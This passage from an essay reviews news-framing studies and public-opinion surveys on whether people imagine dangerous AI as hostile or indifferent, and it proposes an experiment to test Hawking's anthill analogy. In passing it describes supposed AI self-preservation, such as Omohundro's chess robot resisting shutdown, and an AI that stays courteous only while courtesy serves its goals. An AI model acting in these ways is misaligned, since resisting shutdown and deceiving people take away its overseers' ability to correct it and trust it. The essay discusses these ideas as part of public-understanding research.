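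In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched a far larger collection of 125,567 American news articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI. They looked for four common storylines, including one they called "Killer Robots", which appeared 480 times, in roughly 0.4 per cent of the articles. A quarter of those uses were in The New York Times. As a share of AI coverage, the storyline peaked in 2015, the year of Hawking's session, when it was almost as common as the one about an AI race. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues link the peak to a campaign against autonomous weapons, and suggest that a smaller rise in 2017 might be due to Russell's film *Slaughterbots*.

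The search behind these 480 articles was meant mainly to find coverage of weapons, but it also counted any article that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "threat to humanity" or "existential risk". An article that explained the anthill and used the words "existential risk" would have counted toward the Killer Robots total. So the total can't show how often journalists described a machine that hates people. It does suggest that at most a very small share of AI news was about killer machines of any kind, unless many articles described them in words the search missed.

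Researchers who complain of constant references to the Terminator may be right, and so may those who count the articles and find that most are about products and companies. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the research in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). A 2018 British study found that nearly 60 per cent of AI articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage. Nielsen agreed that some articles carry a still from a *Terminator* film, but he thought reporters' larger fault was believing too much of what companies told them.

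People who work on the dangers of AI read a different selection of news from other readers. Nine of the seventeen reports on Hawking's session named the Terminator or Skynet, compared with four mentions in Obozintsev's 64 items. The teacher's question made the film hard to avoid, so the gap overstates the difference. But if film references are concentrated in the small part of the news that covers disaster, experts will see them far more often than other readers.

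Later studies differ on how alarming the coverage is. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 70,000 headlines about AI for alarmist language, which they blame for contributing to needless fear. *Disappointment or hype?*, by Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), found a cautious tone in three leading American newspapers, which wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study, which found that an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper were more critical and nuanced between 2020 and 2023 than people had assumed. These findings can all be true, since a newspaper can print sober articles under frightening headlines.

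*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by two researchers at the University of Malaga, comes closest to measuring how newspapers picture the machine itself. Its index of "AI anxiety" uses headlines that present AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. That description fits both a hostile machine like Skynet and an indifferent one that would flood the Earth without a thought. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the articles and record why each one says the machine would do harm.

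### Why the robot stays in the headline

A reader can learn from just two words, "killer robots", what the danger is and who is in danger. A writer who uses the anthill has to introduce a builder, a project and a nest, then make the comparison, and a headline has room for perhaps ten words. Killer robots also seem to have intentions, because most people imagine a robot with a face and hands. The word "killer" alone doesn't imply malice, since people also speak of killer waves and killer bees.

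Correcting the Terminator picture also tends to repeat it. An editor can't report that Hawking isn't afraid of evil robots without mentioning them, and three of the five headlines that mentioned robots did so only to say that something else was scarier. Hawking's own phrase, "isn't malice but competence", also begins with the idea he wanted to reject. The teacher's question had brought up the Terminator, the press release kept that part, and reporters started from there.

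At many newspapers, an editor writes the headline and chooses the picture after the reporter has finished. A scientist can explain the argument perfectly to the reporter and still find a picture of a chrome skull above the article, which is why Russell asks for a promise first. The editor's main job is to get people to open the article, and several editors who handled Hawking's answers evidently thought his favourite song or his remark about women would do this better than any danger from AI.

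Indifference is harder to convey in pictures, because nobody can photograph a superintelligence or the absence of a feeling. A photograph of a reservoir would fit Hawking's argument better than any picture of a robot, but readers would think the article was about water. A robot at least shows that the article is about AI. Image generators can now illustrate almost anything, yet VentureBeat used one to make its picture of a robot staring at knives.

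## Does the public expect indifferent AI or hostile AI?

People understand the point about indifference if they can think of an AI as dangerous without assuming that it must be conscious or hostile. They can understand it without expecting a disaster, as Caplan did when he agreed with Yudkowsky about the paperclips but stayed unworried. Someone who is very worried about a hostile AI like Skynet has missed the point.

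Calm people can also miss the point about indifference, if they think a lack of feelings makes machines harmless. Good evidence would therefore cover both frightened and unworried people, and include their reasons as well as their level of fear.

### What polls about worry leave out

Pollsters mostly ask how worried people are. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure could include people who expect a robot uprising, factories that boil the oceans, or a dictator in control of AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

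Trends in worry also don't show whether people expect indifferent or hostile AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this has risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while the share of conservatives has barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. The increase among liberals may have happened without any change in their views on why AI would be dangerous.

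Question wording also affects the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the percentages varied. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. The general mood is therefore fairly certain, but "concerned" can refer to jobs or fake videos as easily as to extinction.

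In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities used a more open question, asking 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated from their answers that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI. The researchers put "robots" and "artificial intelligence" in the same category, so they would have counted "killer robots" the same as "an AI with the wrong goal".

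In 2023, YouGov gave people in Britain a list of threats, and about 17 per cent picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it unprompted but worry that saying so will look silly. That worry is the same embarrassment that skluug suspects the advocates themselves feel.

Pollsters have a practical reason not to ask about an AI's motives. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that her team asks the public about general attitudes and avoids very technical terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even so, around a fifth of people say they are not sure on some questions. A question about final goals and intermediate aims would probably leave more people unsure, but a pollster could use the anthill comparison to ask about the same distinction in words that anyone can follow.

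### Reasons for not worrying

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31.2 per cent disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the objections into themes and gives examples.

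The ant comparison could answer some of these objections, and others have nothing to do with motive. The percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, and one person could mention several themes.

| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | Could the ant comparison answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | No |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Only if the reason is that AI won't want to |
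| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | No |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | Partly, because an obedient machine can do harm |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI isn't capable of harm, for instance because it isn't sentient | 5.0% | Yes, where the reason is a lack of feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Partly |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | No |

The 5 per cent who thought AI incapable of harm include the people whose objections the anthill analogy most clearly answers. One thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because AIs "don't experience actual emotion". Another dismissed the problem because, they said, AI can't have consciousness. A third, whose answer the researchers classed under AI's lack of a body, couldn't see why an AI would want people to be extinct, but the engineer in Hawking's analogy doesn't want the ants to be extinct either.

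Such people seem rare. The 0.6 per cent stands for two respondents, so about 340 people must have disagreed. Five per cent of them is about 17 people, or under 2 per cent of everyone in the survey. But 17 is a minimum, because people who explain themselves in a sentence or two give the reason that comes to mind first. Someone who wrote that climate change was more urgent may also have believed that only a hateful machine could be dangerous, but not mentioned it.

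Some people who trusted in human control had missed a different part of the argument, that an AI can cause trouble by doing what it is told. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", but so did the car that raced to the airport. The anthill example alone might not help such a person, because nobody gave the dam builder a badly worded order.

Rethink Priorities didn't sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom simply repeated that AI was risky. So the study offers some evidence about why people reject the warning, but almost none about whether those who accept it imagine hostile AI or indifferent AI.

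### Would a machine that feels be more dangerous?

A survey from May 2024 comes closer to the question of motive. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one sees, hears, and feels pleasure or pain.

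Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. These answers look like support for the Terminator picture, in which AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious.

The result shows that most Americans connect consciousness with danger, but not that they think danger requires it. Someone could believe that an unconscious AI might kill everybody and still agree that a conscious one would be more dangerous. Anyone who thinks consciousness makes no difference, as the Future of Life Institute does, should disagree with the statement, and few people did.

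The public may also connect consciousness with danger for reasons unrelated to hatred. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No majority of the researchers thought so for any of the tasks. People who believe that only a conscious machine can do the hardest jobs will expect conscious machines to be more capable, and may call them more dangerous for that reason alone. They would then be afraid of the machines' competence, as Hawking recommended.

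Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity, and neither group reached a consensus. If most people had imagined a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, they would presumably have rejected this idea.

The same survey suggests how people could misunderstand the warning without a poll about worry revealing it. The typical member of the public saw a 5 per cent chance that AI already had subjective experience and a 60 per cent chance that it would by 2100. Someone who thinks only conscious machines are dangerous could be relaxed about today's systems but alarmed about later ones, and might well answer "concerned" when Quinnipiac asks about a threat to human survival.

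### Testing arguments on strangers

After Hawking's Reddit session in 2015, some people who already worried about AI and had long accepted his argument discussed the session online. One called it a huge success, and another thought Hawking had got the point across well. They were judging from the votes and press coverage, which measure how many people a warning reached. Much of the discussion then turned to a different analogy, about a genie who gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing it up, and to whether there were really only three kinds of genie.

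AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans. The poll had four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, then gave a new estimate.

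In the main round, 65 per cent of people gave the same estimate after seeing the arguments as before, 20 per cent raised theirs and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 per cent. In the first round, which also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, framed as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third worst at raising people's estimates of the chance of disaster, but third best in their ratings of how compelling it was. Another sign that the ratings meant little is that one participant gave an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

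The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. One of them, which AI Impacts calls "catastrophic tools", is that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised estimates less. The one closest to Hawking's is that people will build AIs that pursue goals by themselves, but won't work out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. Grace and Young (2024) call this "competent non-aligned agents" in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. But about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily be partly due to chance.

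A larger trial of the same kind still wouldn't measure what people think about AI's motives, because the participants only estimated how likely disaster was. The ant comparison might lower those estimates even if it helped people understand the argument. Someone who had feared a hateful machine could learn from Hawking's answer that AI needn't hate anybody, feel relieved, and give a lower estimate.

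### What specialists believe

Many AI researchers also seem unfamiliar with the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI about instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by saying that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea.

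About half of respondents, 51 per cent, agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about the theory, so at least roughly 14 per cent of the sample must have agreed without knowing it. People could agree with the statement whether they had in mind Omohundro's robot, which resists shutdown so that it can keep playing chess, or a machine in a film that simply develops a wish to live.

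Another 37 per cent agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own. The share was 29 per cent among those who knew instrumental convergence well and 41 per cent among the rest. Field thinks some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of those Field contacted replied, so the sample may not represent researchers in general.

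Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including an extract by Stuart Russell about AI alignment and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements, including those about tools and self-preservation, before and after reading. This comes closer to testing beliefs about motive than Grace and Young's trial did. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, and the small changes in their answers could have been due to chance.

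When Field asked participants to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one chose the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Another wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI.

Many researchers seem to have human wrongdoers in mind. A University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that malicious use was the most common concern, at 11 per cent of some 3,700 answers. About 3 per cent named a threat to human existence and 4 per cent named alignment or control. One example of malicious use came from a researcher who wasn't worried about anything like HAL or Skynet, but about how people use far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit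 and at other people's expense.

Each researcher was naming their greatest worry, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many thought extinction was possible. A reply that dismisses Skynet also doesn't show what its writer would say about the dam example. The writer may have considered an indifferent machine and found it unlikely, or may have rejected the film version and thought no further.

### The bad guy bias

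In December 2008, while debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a post, "The Bad Guy Bias", that people naturally look for a culprit. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post. Hanson quotes a Washington Post article by Shankar Vedantam, who wrote that a tragedy seems worse to people when there is "a human hand" behind it than when nature, disease or apathy caused it. People therefore pay far more attention to murder victims than to victims of car accidents or smoking. Hanson concluded that the same bias should make people worry more about evil aliens than about unintentional catastrophe.

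Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that he had seen this himself. People kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI, instead of trying to understand how a well-intentioned project could go wrong. His reply would also fit the 2015 headlines about greedy owners and the researchers who now worry most about malicious use.

The psychology behind the post only partly supports it. In Vedantam's article, the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes a narrower finding, that people judge harm from an action to be worse than harm from a failure to act. They want more punishment for the person who acted and more compensation for the victims. But the engineer who floods an anthill does act, and so would an AI that took the land people live on. Baron's finding therefore gives no reason to think that people would be unconcerned about either.

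Vedantam's broader claim is about whether anyone is to blame. An indifferent AI falls between his examples, because it acts and plans like a murderer but wishes nobody harm, like a disease. Experiments that compare murders with diseases can't show whether people would treat it like a murderer or like a disease. Baron also discussed blame and sympathy after the event, which may have little to do with whether people remember a warning beforehand.

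Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that psychologists have consistently found that terrorism gets far more public attention than natural disasters, although disasters have been much more destructive. Some of this extra attention may be sensible because terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can choose a new target when people defend the old one. If people pay attention to terrorists partly because terrorists can plan, and not only because they hate, then an indifferent superintelligence should frighten people too, since it could also plan.

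The British survey about extinction suggests that people can keep a danger in mind even when nobody intends it. Climate change was the most common answer, at 58 per cent, ahead of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 per cent and pandemics at 37 per cent. A quarter named asteroids or other events in space, compared with 9 per cent for AI. Like Hawking's flood, climate change is a side effect of people pursuing other goals. Driving to work helps warm the planet, though hardly any drivers want that.

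The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI, since climate change has had decades of news coverage and school lessons, and people can see floods and fires. Campaigners also often give it villains, such as oil companies. And when Rethink Priorities combined the answers about war and weapons of mass destruction, 75 per cent of people had named at least one, more than for any other group of threats. Still, a bias towards culprits hasn't stopped people from thinking of climate change. Grace and Young's results also count slightly against Hanson's idea, because one of their better arguments, that AI might change the world too fast, gives readers nobody to hate.

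People can regulate the makers of AI without settling what it would feel. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which would make sense whether they feared hostile or indifferent AI. A warning about hostile AI might still be easier to act on, because it gives people an enemy to stop.

Beliefs about motive matter more when people decide whether the danger has passed. A thousand courteous conversations with an AI system give someone who fears malice good reason to relax, but they should do less to reassure someone who fears indifference, since an AI can be courteous for as long as courtesy is useful or doesn't interfere with its goals. People who don't realize the warnings are about indifference might therefore support strict rules while AI systems misbehave and lose interest once the systems become pleasant.

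### How to test the anthill

None of these researchers gave people the ant comparison and then asked what motive they expected a dangerous AI to have. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. It could assign adults at random to one of four short texts:

| Text | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Hawking's paragraph about the dam | Whether the comparison changes beliefs about motive |
| The same argument without ants | Whether the ants add anything |
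| A news item that quotes Hawking under a headline about killer robots | Whether the headline undoes the argument |
| Grace and Young's paragraph about music | What people say when they have read no argument |

The researchers would first ask how likely an AI disaster was, to separate that question from the others. They would then ask everyone, including people who thought a disaster impossible, to suppose that a very advanced AI had killed a great many people, and to choose the most likely reason. The options, in random order, would be that it wanted to hurt people, that it saw them as a threat, that they were in the way of something else it wanted, that it had broken down, that a person had ordered it to, or that they weren't sure. Two more questions would ask whether an AI without feelings could have killed them and whether it would have known that people would die. The last question would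 identify readers who, like Griffin in The Independent, took the flooded anthill for an accident.

People who had just read about ants in the way of a dam might pick "in the way" only because they recognised the words. So the experiment would also need a new case without ants or dams, such as a polite AI with no feelings that runs a country's power stations and has the single goal of making electricity as cheap as possible. Participants would write whether this AI could be dangerous and why, and the people classifying the answers wouldn't know which text each participant had read.

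The groups would have to be much larger than Grace and Young's. Suppose that 30 per cent of people in the music group choose "in the way", and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The number of people in each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

With 45 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a rise of about 28 percentage points or more. To find out whether the effect lasted, they would ask the questions again a month later. If 30 per cent of people dropped out by then, they would need to start with about 505 in each group, or roughly 2,000 in all.

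In the second round, participants would also write down what they remembered of the text before seeing any questions about motive. Forgetting the ants would do no harm if they remembered the argument. But some might remember the ants and write that a superintelligence will look down on people as vermin, which is closer to de Garis's warning than to Hawking's.
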